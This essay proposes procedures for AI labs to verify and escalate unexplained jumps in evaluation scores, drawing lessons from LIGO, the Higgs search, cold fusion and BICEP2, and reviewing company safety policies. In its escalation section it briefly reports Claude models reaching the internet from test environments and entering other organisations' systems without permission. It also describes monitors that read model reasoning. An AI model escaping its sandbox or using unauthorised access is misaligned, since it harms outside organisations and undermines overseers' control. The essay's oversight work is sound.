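The committee's members all belonged to LIGO or Virgo and would share the credit for a discovery. Two had helped run the response at the detectors. Outside referees saw the paper only after the journal received it on January 21, three weeks before publication. Journal referees normally judge a paper without repeating the experiment, so LIGO's main protection against error was its own members' willingness to challenge one another.

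*Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) later reanalysed the signal with better calibration and more data. One program's score for it fell from 23.6 to 22.7, but the signal remained the strongest event of the run.

### What a second experiment adds

A single collaboration analysed the data from both LIGO detectors, whereas two rival teams, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass. On July 4, 2012, CERN (2012) announced that both teams had observed a new particle with a mass of around 125 to 126 GeV, and that ATLAS had done so at a significance of 5 sigma. CERN called the results preliminary and described the particle only as "consistent with" the Higgs boson.

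In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Junk and Lyons (2021) explain that the Large Hadron Collider has detectors that overlap in purpose but differ in design, so that a weakness in one technology is less likely to affect both results. The teams also compete, and each normally keeps its work confidential until it releases a preliminary result, which makes it harder for one to steer its analysis toward the other's answer.

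But ATLAS and CMS used the same proton beams and relied on much the same theory to predict ordinary collisions. If that theory had underestimated the background, both could have seen a false excess. The same two teams later saw the 750 GeV bump, which was a fluctuation. Their Higgs evidence was much stronger, and agreement between two weak results is much weaker evidence than agreement between two strong ones.

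A result can be wrong even after many experiments confirm it. In 2003, four experiments reported a particle called the Θ⁺, made of four quarks and an antiquark, with significances of 4 to 5 sigma. Six more experiments reported evidence for it over the next couple of years. Larger studies then found no sign of it, including a follow-up to one of the original experiments that used the same reaction and beam energy. Junk and Lyons suggest that the teams may have estimated the background poorly or selected their data without blinding. Separate teams can easily make the same mistake, so a lab should consider both how many checks a result has passed and how those checks could all fail together.

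### Six stages for a lab

The table adapts these practices to an unexplained evaluation result. The owners, conditions and deadlines are proposals. All deadlines run from when somebody notices the jump. Once the evidence is safe, the lab should start the other stages in parallel where it can.

| Stage | Owner | Passing condition | Deadline | What staff may say inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
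| 1. Preserve the evidence | Evaluation engineer on duty | A colleague can restart the run from saved copies of the model, code, questions and settings, and the answers and logs are safe | 4 hours | "We're checking an unexplained score" |
| 2. Rerun | Evaluation team | Five new runs keep at least three quarters of the gain on average, and the old model gets its usual score | 1 day | "The score repeats" |
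| 3. Check the harness | Engineers who did not build it | The gain remains with a second harness and grader, and experts find no large fault in the answer key | 4 days | "We haven't found a fault that explains it" |
| 4. Check contamination | Data specialists from outside the model's training team | Leaks and gamed answers explain less than a quarter of the gain | 1 week | "We haven't found a leak that explains it" |
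| 5. Test on fresh material | A team with no stake in the result | The gain reaches three sigma on new questions | 2 weeks | "The gain holds on new questions" |
| 6. Bring in an outside evaluator | An organisation the lab does not control | It finds the gain with its own questions, harness and grader | 6 weeks | "An outside evaluator found the same gain", with the evaluator's caveats |

In the first stage, the lab should save everything that might change or disappear, including the model's weights, the prompts, the random seeds, the versions of all tools, and any web pages the model read. Some records can't be reconstructed afterward, as LIGO's missing logs showed, so the lab should routinely record which programs run on its evaluation machines and who has access to them. LIGO had to hold its detectors' settings fixed for weeks, but a lab can usually save a copy of the checkpoint and continue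 training.

A rerun should include an older model whose score the lab already knows. If that model's score looks wrong, the other scores may be wrong too. Physicists call a known signal used this way a "standard candle".

The third and fourth stages use the fault search and contamination tests from earlier sections. The conditions for both stages concern what the lab has found, so the lab may report only that. For example, "We haven't found a leak" is accurate even if the search missed paraphrases of test items in the training data.

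For the fifth stage, "no stake" should mean that the team includes nobody who helped train the model or whose pay, promotion or release date depends on the outcome. Large physics experiments have separate groups that calibrate the detectors for every analysis, which makes it harder for a team to adjust the calibration in favour of its own result. A lab could similarly have a permanent group that writes new questions for all its models.

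LIGO also controlled how much it told others as the evidence developed. *Localization and broadband follow-up of the gravitational-wave transient GW150914* (2016) explains that LIGO and Virgo alerted partner observatories because the estimated false-alarm rate met a threshold they had set in advance, one per month. They waited until October 3 to tell the partners that the signal looked like merging black holes. The partners needed the alert quickly to point their telescopes, which they could do without the interpretation.

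The limits on what staff may say are meant to stop a rumour that "the model can do this now" from spreading before anyone has checked it. They should not apply to the people who decide on safeguards, who need the full results immediately and should not wait for the stages to finish. If a stage misses its deadline, the lab should count it as not passed and tell those people why.

### How three checks change the odds

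Suppose a lab sees a jump and assigns a 10% probability to chance, 40% to a measurement fault, 30% to contamination and 20% to a real gain. For simplicity, real gains here include those from better elicitation. The lab then estimates how likely the jump would be to survive each check under each explanation. The figures are illustrative.

| Cause | Starting probability | Survives rerun | Survives second harness | Survives fresh questions | Product | Final probability |
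|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Measurement fault | 40% | 95% | 10% | 50% | 0.0190 | 9.1% |
| Contamination | 30% | 95% | 95% | 10% | 0.0271 | 13.0% |
| Real gain | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0.1625 | 77.8% |

The product multiplies the starting probability by the three survival rates. Dividing each product by the sum of all four gives the final probability:

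0.1625 / (0.0002 + 0.0190 + 0.0271 + 0.1625) ≈ 0.78

If the jump is due to chance, it has a 95% probability of appearing again under the second harness. It has already appeared again in a rerun, so the luck probably lies in the choice of questions, and the second harness uses the same questions.

The probability of a real gain rises from 20% to 22% after the rerun, 37% after the second harness and 78% after the fresh questions. The rerun adds little because it is expected to succeed under every explanation except chance. It is most useful if it fails, which would raise the probability that chance explains the jump from 10% to 68%. Fresh questions are the most informative single check. Used alone, they would raise the probability of a real gain from 20% to 43%, so the lab should begin writing them on the first day.

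If the jump passed the first two checks but disappeared on the fresh questions, the probability of a real gain would fall to about 6%, and contamination would become the most likely explanation, at 85%. But about 19% of real gains would fail at least one of the three checks (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90), so a failed check is a good reason not to announce a gain but does not prove that a model is safe.

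The starting probabilities matter too. If the lab had given a real gain only a 5% chance and raised the other probabilities in proportion, the same three successes would bring the chance of a real gain to 42%. The lab should write down its starting probabilities before the checks begin.

### When the checks share a flaw

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent once the cause is known. For example, if a measurement fault caused the jump, surviving the second harness must not make the jump more likely to survive the fresh questions. This assumption fails if both checks use the same broken grader. The next table shows how the 78% changes when checks share a flaw.

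| What the checks share | Changed survival rate | Probability of a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original assumptions | None | 78% |
| A one-in-four chance that the second harness repeats the fault | Fault, second harness: 10% becomes 31% | 65% |
| The second harness definitely uses the same faulty part | Fault, second harness: 10% becomes 95% | 44% |
| The fresh questions use that part as well | Fault, fresh questions: 50% also becomes 95% | 30% |
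| The fresh questions also resemble the leaked ones | Contamination, fresh questions: 10% also becomes 90% | 22% |

In the last case, the jump has passed three checks, but the probability has barely changed from its initial 20%. Someone who didn't know about the shared flaws would still calculate 78%.

The lab should list the questions, answer key, grader, harness, machines and people that each check shares with the original test. It should replace the shared parts that most plausibly caused the jump. If it can't replace one, it should raise the survival rates and recalculate.

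An outside evaluator can help a great deal if its test is separate from the lab's. Suppose it uses its own questions, harness and grader, and the jump would reappear 5% of the time if caused by chance, 10% if caused by a fault or contamination, and 90% if real. If the jump did reappear, the probability of a real gain would rise from 78% to 97%. If the evaluator instead reran the lab's questions in the lab's harness, the result would be about equally likely under all the remaining explanations, and the probability would stay near 78%.

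An evaluator using its own set-up may elicit less from the model than the lab did, as Epoch AI may have done with o3-mini on FrontierMath. The evaluator should therefore run the lab's set-up first, to check that it can reproduce the original score, and then its own. If only the second score is low, the lab and the evaluator can look for what differs between the set-ups before concluding that the gain is false.

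### Costs of staged verification

The most obvious drawback is delay. LIGO could spend 150 days investigating a signal from black holes that had merged more than a billion years ago. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so two new models might be released before an equally long investigation ended. Even the six weeks allowed above would take up more than half of the time between those releases. Labs therefore have a reason to run the stages in parallel and to base temporary safeguards on early results, but not to announce an unverified gain.

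If a lab replaces a model before the checks finish, it should still keep the old and new checkpoints working and test the replacement with the same fresh questions and second harness. If the replacement shows the gain too, that is some further evidence that the gain is real, but much weaker evidence than a separate test, because both models may have learned from the same contaminated data. The lab can reuse the questions and harness after the original model is gone, which spreads the work of building them over several investigations.

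Outside evaluators are scarce, and a careful review takes time. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Labs should reserve full outside checks for jumps in dangerous skills and for gains they plan to announce, and should arrange contracts and access in advance. The fee should not depend on the finding. An evaluator that relies on one lab for most of its income has a stake in the result, even if its staff don't work for the lab.

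Keeping results secret stops unfinished work from becoming a public claim, but it means fewer people can find mistakes. Junk and Lyons warn that a collaboration can fall into "group-think" by repeating the same arguments to itself. Physics experiments usually have their own statistics committees because results are confidential and teams don't trust rivals to give unbiased advice. AI labs have similar reasons not to check one another's unreleased models, so independent organisations are more valuable for this work.

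The evaluator also needs to keep its private questions secret. If it runs them on the lab's servers, the lab could store them, and they could end up in a later model's training data. The lab should turn off logging for these tests or delete the logs under the evaluator's supervision. The evaluator should still replace the questions before relying on them again, since it may be unable to verify that every copy is gone.

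## Internal escalation while the cause is unknown

An AI model may already be in use while a lab checks its score, so the lab may have to restrict the model before it knows whether the model has improved at all. LIGO, by contrast, could take its time to check a strange signal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The tests pointed to large advances in programming and hacking. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Earlier models had reached only the level below, "High". On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it told the public the next day.

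While it was still testing Astra, the company paused internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity.

### A rule for the waiting period

Until a lab knows what caused a jump in evaluation results, it should treat the gain as possibly real when making safety decisions and as unproven when making public claims.

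1. *An unexplained jump has a fair chance of being real.* The worked example in the previous section started at 20%. This premise is weak for small jumps, so the rule should apply only to jumps large enough to investigate.

2. *Harm can happen before the checks finish.* Even the checks can cause it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. If a model's hacking score has just jumped, rerunning the test in the same environment could be a mistake.

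3. *A temporary restriction is easier to undo than the harm.* A lab can restore access in an hour, but it can't recover stolen model weights. Restrictions do have costs, though. Staff lose a tool they rely on, and defenders lose time they could have spent fixing software. A restriction that nobody reviews can also become permanent by neglect.

4. *An early announcement gains little and is hard to take back.* Rivals may speed up in response, and a later correction may not slow them down again. But silence can leave outsiders unprotected if the ability is real. The rule should therefore forbid claims of achievement but allow warnings. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level was a warning, and it would have been accurate even if Astra had turned out to be less capable. Warnings can also work as advertising, so a lab should state how weak its evidence is.

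The rule is consistent because the lab uses one probability for two decisions, each with its own standard of evidence.

### An expected-cost example

Suppose a lab sees a jump on a hacking test. It estimates that if the gain is real and the model stays in normal use for two weeks, there is a 2% chance of an incident that costs $5 billion. The expected loss in that case is $100 million. The table uses invented figures to compare three possible responses.

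| Action | Cost or benefit | Worth doing if the probability of a real gain is above |
|---|---|---|
| Add monitoring | Costs $0.5 million and prevents a quarter of the expected loss | 2% |
| Restrict the model as well | Costs $10 million in total and prevents 90% of the expected loss | 15% |
| Announce the gain two weeks early | Earns $5 million if the gain is real and loses $50 million if it is not | 91% |

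The 15% comes from comparing restriction with monitoring alone. Restriction costs $9.5 million more but prevents another $65 million of expected loss if the gain is real, and 9.5/65 is about 15%.

If the gain has a 20% chance of being real, the lab should restrict the model but not announce the gain. An early announcement would lose $39 million on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 50). With the survival rates from the previous section, a gain that survives a rerun but disappears under a second harness has a 2.6% chance of being real, so the lab could go back to monitoring alone. A gain that survives the rerun, the second harness and fresh questions has a 78% chance, which is still too low for an announcement. If it also survives a separate outside test, the probability rises to 97%, which is high enough.

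For a jump in school mathematics scores, the lab might put the chance of an incident at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would then be $50,000, so even monitoring would cost more than it saved, no matter how certain the lab was that the gain was real.

The weak point of this calculation is the estimate of harm, which nobody can make accurately. If the chance of an incident were 0.2% instead of 2%, restriction would never be worthwhile. If it were 20%, restriction would be worthwhile above about 1.5%. Somebody who wants to release the model can therefore get almost any answer by adjusting one number. The lab should agree on these figures before any jump occurs, and people not responsible for sales should set them.

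### False alarms and commercial pressure

Most alerts will be false, because a jump has only a 20% starting probability of being a real gain. The investigation thresholds proposed earlier would produce about three alerts by chance over 20 checkpoints, two of them on dangerous skills, and broken graders and leaked answers would add more. Staff who have seen several false alarms may respond slowly to the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

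A lab can limit alert fatigue by making the first response small. A safety officer can read an alert in a few minutes, but withdrawing a tool from the whole company five times for every real gain would quickly lose the staff's support. Too many compulsory checks can also make each check worse. Anthropic's 2024 policy lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

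A lab can also respond to false alarms by raising the threshold that triggers them. Google's policy allows this when a model triggers an alert but proves to be far from a dangerous level. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but a lab under pressure could raise the threshold every time a model reaches it. Nobody should change a threshold while an alert is open, and someone who does not work on the model should approve any later change.

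Competition can weaken safeguards more directly. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google's policy also lets it consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected.

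A rival's behaviour may affect how much harm a release would add to the world, but it is not evidence about whether a jump is real, so labs should ignore it in the first days of an alert. One useful protection is Anthropic's rule that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

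### What the companies' own policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 company policies that cover accountability, compared with 9 that cover how often to run evaluations and 8 that set conditions for halting development plans.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a schedule for reports instead of tests. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions, then inform the board and the trust.

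The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This requirement covers only the automation of research and the risk that the model itself acts against human interests. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so an unexplained score does not by itself trigger the deadline. The policy has no threshold for hacking ability.

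The threshold for automated AI research is the closest thing to an escalation trigger for surprising results. It describes a doubled pace of progress, and an unexplained jump in a capability index could be evidence of that. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

**Google DeepMind.** Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) has the most developed warning system of the three. It defines "critical capability levels" for severe risks, lower "tracked" levels for some less severe risks, and alert thresholds meant to be crossed before a model reaches a critical level. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, staff check after each round of post-training whether performance has risen materially. If it has, and the rise could undermine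 the case that the model is safe, Google assesses the model again.

A large jump can therefore trigger a new assessment even if no one can explain it, but this requirement applies to versions that Google plans to release. If a model reaches the critical level for hacking, Google requires stronger protection of its weights but does not require extra safeguards on internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by staff. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the policy does not name its members or give it a deadline.

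The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 15, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach. The framework tracks biological and chemical skills, hacking, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In the Astra case, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, which is the right standard for a result that nobody fully understands yet.

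None of these published policies sets a deadline in hours for telling anyone about a surprising score. The companies may have internal procedures that do.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to add more oversight. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers:

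- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

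The accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments. The accord could still help with unexplained jumps by giving staff people outside the model's team to alert, but the companies would have to write that role into the new standards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

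Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab restricting a model because of a large gain. The company first made an early version available to staff on February 24, 2026. Before that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, it introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour and required it before wider internal use as an agent. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic later reported involved early internal versions, which supports reviewing a model before staff use it as well as before release.

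Internal testing then revealed the hacking ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the testers were most concerned that the model could turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its scaling policy, which has no threshold for hacking, did not require this.

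Anthropic (2026) instead gave access to Project Glasswing, a programme it set up with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to secure important software. It also committed $100 million in credits for using the model. By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These flaws are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because software developers can check each one.

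The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. About a month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer checkpoint completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, but the result shows why a lab should clear or restrict individual checkpoints, since two versions with the same name can differ in dangerous ways.

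Restricting outsiders' access fits the rule of treating a gain as possibly real. Anthropic restricted internal use much less, and its staff relied heavily on the model. This may have been justified, but outsiders can't easily judge. Anthropic removed some passages from its public assessment of the model's risks, though it showed them to technical staff and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. Its main public accounts explain what the model could do and why the company restricted it, but they don't include a timeline like LIGO's that shows who first saw a surprising score, whom they told and how long each decision took.

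Anthropic restricted the model for two months and later released its successor in two versions. The general version, Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking. Anthropic offered the other version, Mythos 5, without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners.

### A recommended escalation ladder

The escalation levels below are a recommendation and go further than the policies described above. The level depends on the size of the jump and how dangerous the skill is. Legal reporting deadlines apply separately.

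| Size of the jump | Ordinary skill, such as school mathematics | Skill with some dangerous uses, such as general programming | Dangerous skill, such as hacking, weapons-related biology or AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough to investigate | Rung 1 | Rung 1 | Rung 2 |
| Also more than 5 points above the predicted range | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 |
| The lab can no longer rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Rung 4 |

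The next table gives the response at each rung. All times run from when somebody first notices the jump.

| | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 | Rung 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know, and how soon | Head of evaluations, 24 hours | Duty safety officer, 4 hours | Duty safety officer, 1 hour; heads of safety and security, 4 hours; chief executive, 24 hours | Duty safety officer, 1 hour; heads of safety and security and chief executive, 4 hours; board committee and external auditor, 24 hours |
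| Training | Continues | Continues, with extra checkpoints saved | Continues with monitoring | Pauses unless it meets stricter security rules |
| Internal use | Unchanged | Continues with monitoring | No new uses; existing ones continue with monitoring and no open internet access | Investigators only, in an isolated environment |
| Outside access | Unchanged | No new access until the rerun is finished | No new access; stricter filters for existing users | No new access; the lab blocks the dangerous skill for existing users, or withdraws the model if it can't |
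| Who may stand the alert down | Head of evaluations | Duty safety officer | Head of safety and a reviewer from outside the model's team, jointly | Board committee, after advice from the head of safety and an outside evaluator |
| How staff record dissent | Entry in the alert log | Entry in the log, with a written reply within 2 days | Objection goes unedited to the chief executive and board committee | Same as rung 3, and objectors may address the committee before it decides |

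The duty safety officer, who sees every real score on dangerous skills while the analysts work blind, should be able to impose any of these restrictions alone and at any hour. Lifting those on rungs 3 and 4 takes more people, because a mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken release. The people who can lift restrictions should review them every three days so that none becomes permanent by neglect. If they miss a review, the restrictions stay.

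A lab should stand down an alert only when it has a written explanation of the jump and evidence for it, such as the gain disappearing once the grader is repaired. Failing to find a fault makes a real gain more likely, so it is not a reason to stand down. If the gain proves real, the alert ends only when permanent safeguards are in place. In either case, the decision should cover only the checkpoints the lab tested.

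The external auditor could test the escalation ladder by planting a false jump, as LIGO's injection team did with fake signals, and measuring how long the news takes to reach the right people. The duty safety officer would have to know about the drill, so somebody else should fill that role during it. Regular drills would also show whether staff had begun to ignore alerts.

### The same jump in mathematics, hacking and biology

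Suppose a checkpoint's score rises from 40% to 55% on a 200-question test, and the lab had predicted a gain of 0 to 8 points. If the test covers school mathematics, the jump belongs on rung 1. The lab tells the head of evaluations within a day, begins the checks, and lets everyone keep using the model. It should also run its tests of dangerous skills on the same checkpoint, because a broad improvement in reasoning could raise those scores too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that performed strongly across the board, not as a specialised hacking tool.

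If the test covers hacking, the same scores put the jump on at least rung 3, because the gain is 7 points above the predicted range. Suppose the lab has also set a capability threshold at 60%. The old checkpoint's score of 40% had an upper limit of about 46%, so the lab could rule out that it had reached the threshold. The new checkpoint's upper limit is about 61%, so the lab can no longer rule this out, and the jump moves to rung 4. The lab should do the rerun on isolated machines with no route to the internet.

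A jump on a biology test would call for the same level of escalation but a different response. Software developers can quickly check whether an attack on a program works, but nobody should build a weapon to test a model's instructions. The lab would have to rely on indirect tests and expert judgement, so the uncertainty would probably last longer. Sharing the model would also help less. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, but a society can't patch its vulnerability to a disease the way developers patch software. The lab should therefore limit access to a few specialists who can assess the risk, and block the relevant answers for everyone else.

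### Protecting staff who disagree

The staff who ran the tests are the most likely to notice that an alert has ended too early, but they may fear for their jobs if they object. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches of its policy, and lets them report anonymously and to more than one recipient. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

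These protections don't fully cover unexplained jumps. The reporting process is for breaches of the policy, which don't include an engineer's concern that colleagues have misread a score. A quarterly update would also arrive too late to affect an alert that lasts two weeks.

Staff also need access to the evidence. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, Anthropic had committed to sharing the full reports with all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this commitment because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely, but fewer people can now spot a mistake.

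A lab should therefore routinely record disagreement about a result. Anyone with access to the evidence should be able to add a dated objection, named or anonymous, that managers can't edit or delete. This should include objections that a restriction is unnecessary, since those may also be right. Whoever ends the alert should answer each objection in writing. Six months later, someone outside the team should compare the objections with what the lab has since learned about the model and correct the alert thresholds accordingly.

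## Public announcement and disclosure

Once a lab has dealt with the immediate danger from an unexplained jump, it has to decide what to tell outsiders. It can make the mistake of announcing a gain that later disappears, or of saying so little that outsiders can't judge the model's risk. The cold fusion and BICEP2 announcements are well-known examples of the first mistake, and in both cases the scientists feared that rivals would publish first.

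### Cold fusion

At a University of Utah press conference on March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and powers the sun, where the core temperature is about 15 million degrees. Pons and Fleischmann ran an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The current packed deuterium into a palladium rod, and they said the cell then gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

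Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, had been working on a similar experiment. The two groups had agreed to send their papers to the journal *Nature* together on March 24. The University of Utah, which was seeking patents, announced its results the day before.

Journalists therefore heard about the result before other scientists could read about it. Pons and Fleischmann's paper appeared in a chemistry journal on April 10. Until then, researchers worked from faxed manuscripts and news footage. The paper left out much of what others needed to repeat the work, and it reported no control cells filled with ordinary water, which should not have produced the effect. The reported radiation was also far too low for the heat to have come from the known fusion reactions of deuterium. One watt of heat from those reactions would come with about a trillion neutrons a second, enough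 to endanger anyone in the room, but Pons and Fleischmann reported about 40,000.

Some laboratories quickly announced that they had confirmed the effect. Georgia Tech reported neutrons on April 10 and withdrew the claim three days later, after finding that its detector responded to heat. On May 1, 39 days after the press conference, a team from Caltech told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that it had found no extra heat and no neutrons. It also showed that poorly stirred liquid could give misleading temperature readings.

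By then Utah's legislature had approved $5 million for the research, and the university had asked Congress for $25 million more. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy called the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special funding programme. Thirty years later, a team funded by Google reported no sign of the effect after several years of new experiments.

### BICEP2

BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that measured the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, a process they call inflation. Inflation would have produced gravitational waves that would have left a swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the radiation's polarisation (the direction in which it vibrates).

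On March 17, 2014, the BICEP2 team announced at Harvard that it had found this pattern. It estimated r, a measure of the strength of the gravitational waves, at 0.20. The data disfavoured a value of zero at 7 sigma, or 5.9 sigma after the team subtracted its best model of dust. Millions of people watched a Stanford video in which a team member surprised Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflation theory, at his front door with the news. The team posted its papers and data the same day, but no journal had reviewed them.

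Dust in our galaxy also gives off polarised microwaves, and these can form the same pattern. Dust becomes much brighter relative to the background at higher frequencies, so telescopes can separate the two by observing at several frequencies. BICEP2 observed at only one, 150 gigahertz. The team estimated the dust using models, one of which relied on a slide from a conference talk about Planck, a European satellite. The Planck team had not yet released its dust measurements for that part of the sky.

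In May the physicist Raphael Flauger argued that the BICEP2 team had misread the slide. The map on it included unpolarised light from distant galaxies, which made the dust look less polarised than it was. By the time *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in June, the team had dropped the dust model based on the slide and added a warning that dust might explain the entire excess. In September Planck's data showed about enough dust in that part of the sky to explain the excess.

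The two teams then combined their data. Planck had mapped the sky at 353 gigahertz, where dust outshines the background, so they could scale that map down and remove the dust from BICEP2's measurement. In January 2015 they reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves from inflation. They put r below 0.12, with 95% confidence.

The pattern BICEP2 reported was real and about as strong as the team had said, but the explanation was wrong. If the team had announced an excess of B-modes at one frequency and asked Planck to help identify the source, it would not have had to withdraw any claim.

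### Early openness and waiting

In 2011, OPERA's physicists asked others to scrutinise their neutrino result and declined to interpret it. Newspapers still exaggerated it, writing that Einstein might be wrong, but the careful wording made clear to other physicists what the team was and wasn't claiming.

The main argument for disclosing early is that outsiders find errors. Flauger found a serious problem in BICEP2's dust estimate within two months, partly because the team had published so much. Results are also hard to keep secret. LIGO told its members to stay silent about the gravitational wave it detected in September 2015, but the physicist Lawrence Krauss posted a rumour about it on Twitter 11 days after the detection. A lab that says nothing may have to respond to a leak without a prepared statement.

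People who favour waiting reply that the first headline reaches more people than the correction does, and that money may be committed in between, as happened in Utah. This argument is stronger for AI labs than for physicists, because nobody outside a lab can rerun an eval on an unreleased checkpoint, whereas anyone with some palladium and heavy water could try cold fusion. Announcing such an eval result therefore invites comment but little testing. Even OPERA's many critics could only calculate that its result was unlikely, and it was the experiment's own staff who found the loose cable.

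A lab should show an unexplained result early to a few people who can test it, but wait before claiming an achievement in public. It need not wait to warn the public about a possible danger.

### Erdős problems and the Mathematical Olympiad

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks on his website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. His site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, even if one has been published.

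Weil deleted the post. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that finding forgotten solutions in old papers is useful, since the papers often describe the problem in different terms. An accurate post would still have been good news for the company. Asking Bloom before publishing would have prevented the mistake.

OpenAI's announcement of its International Mathematical Olympiad result in July 2025 was a different kind of failure, because the result seems to have been right. On July 19, the day of the closing ceremony, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists hired by the company had graded the proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the competition's official graders had marked its model's work.

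A coordinator at the competition said that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait a week after the ceremony, so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI replied that it had not received this request, and that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony ended. OpenAI also published its model's proofs, which let mathematicians check them. But it would have lost little by waiting a few days for official grading, and would have avoided the dispute.

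Readers can also be too sceptical. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing AI called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 with a computer-checked proof. AI has since proved major open problems in mathematics. Someone who dismissed these results because of Weil's mistaken post in October 2025 would have badly underestimated the models. Mathematicians can ask to see a proof and check it without relying on the company's reputation, which readers can't do with a benchmark score.

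### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A company can also mislead people by choosing the more reassuring of two accurate statements. Anthropic's mid-August 2026 risk report covered its models as of July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing most of the code added to its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

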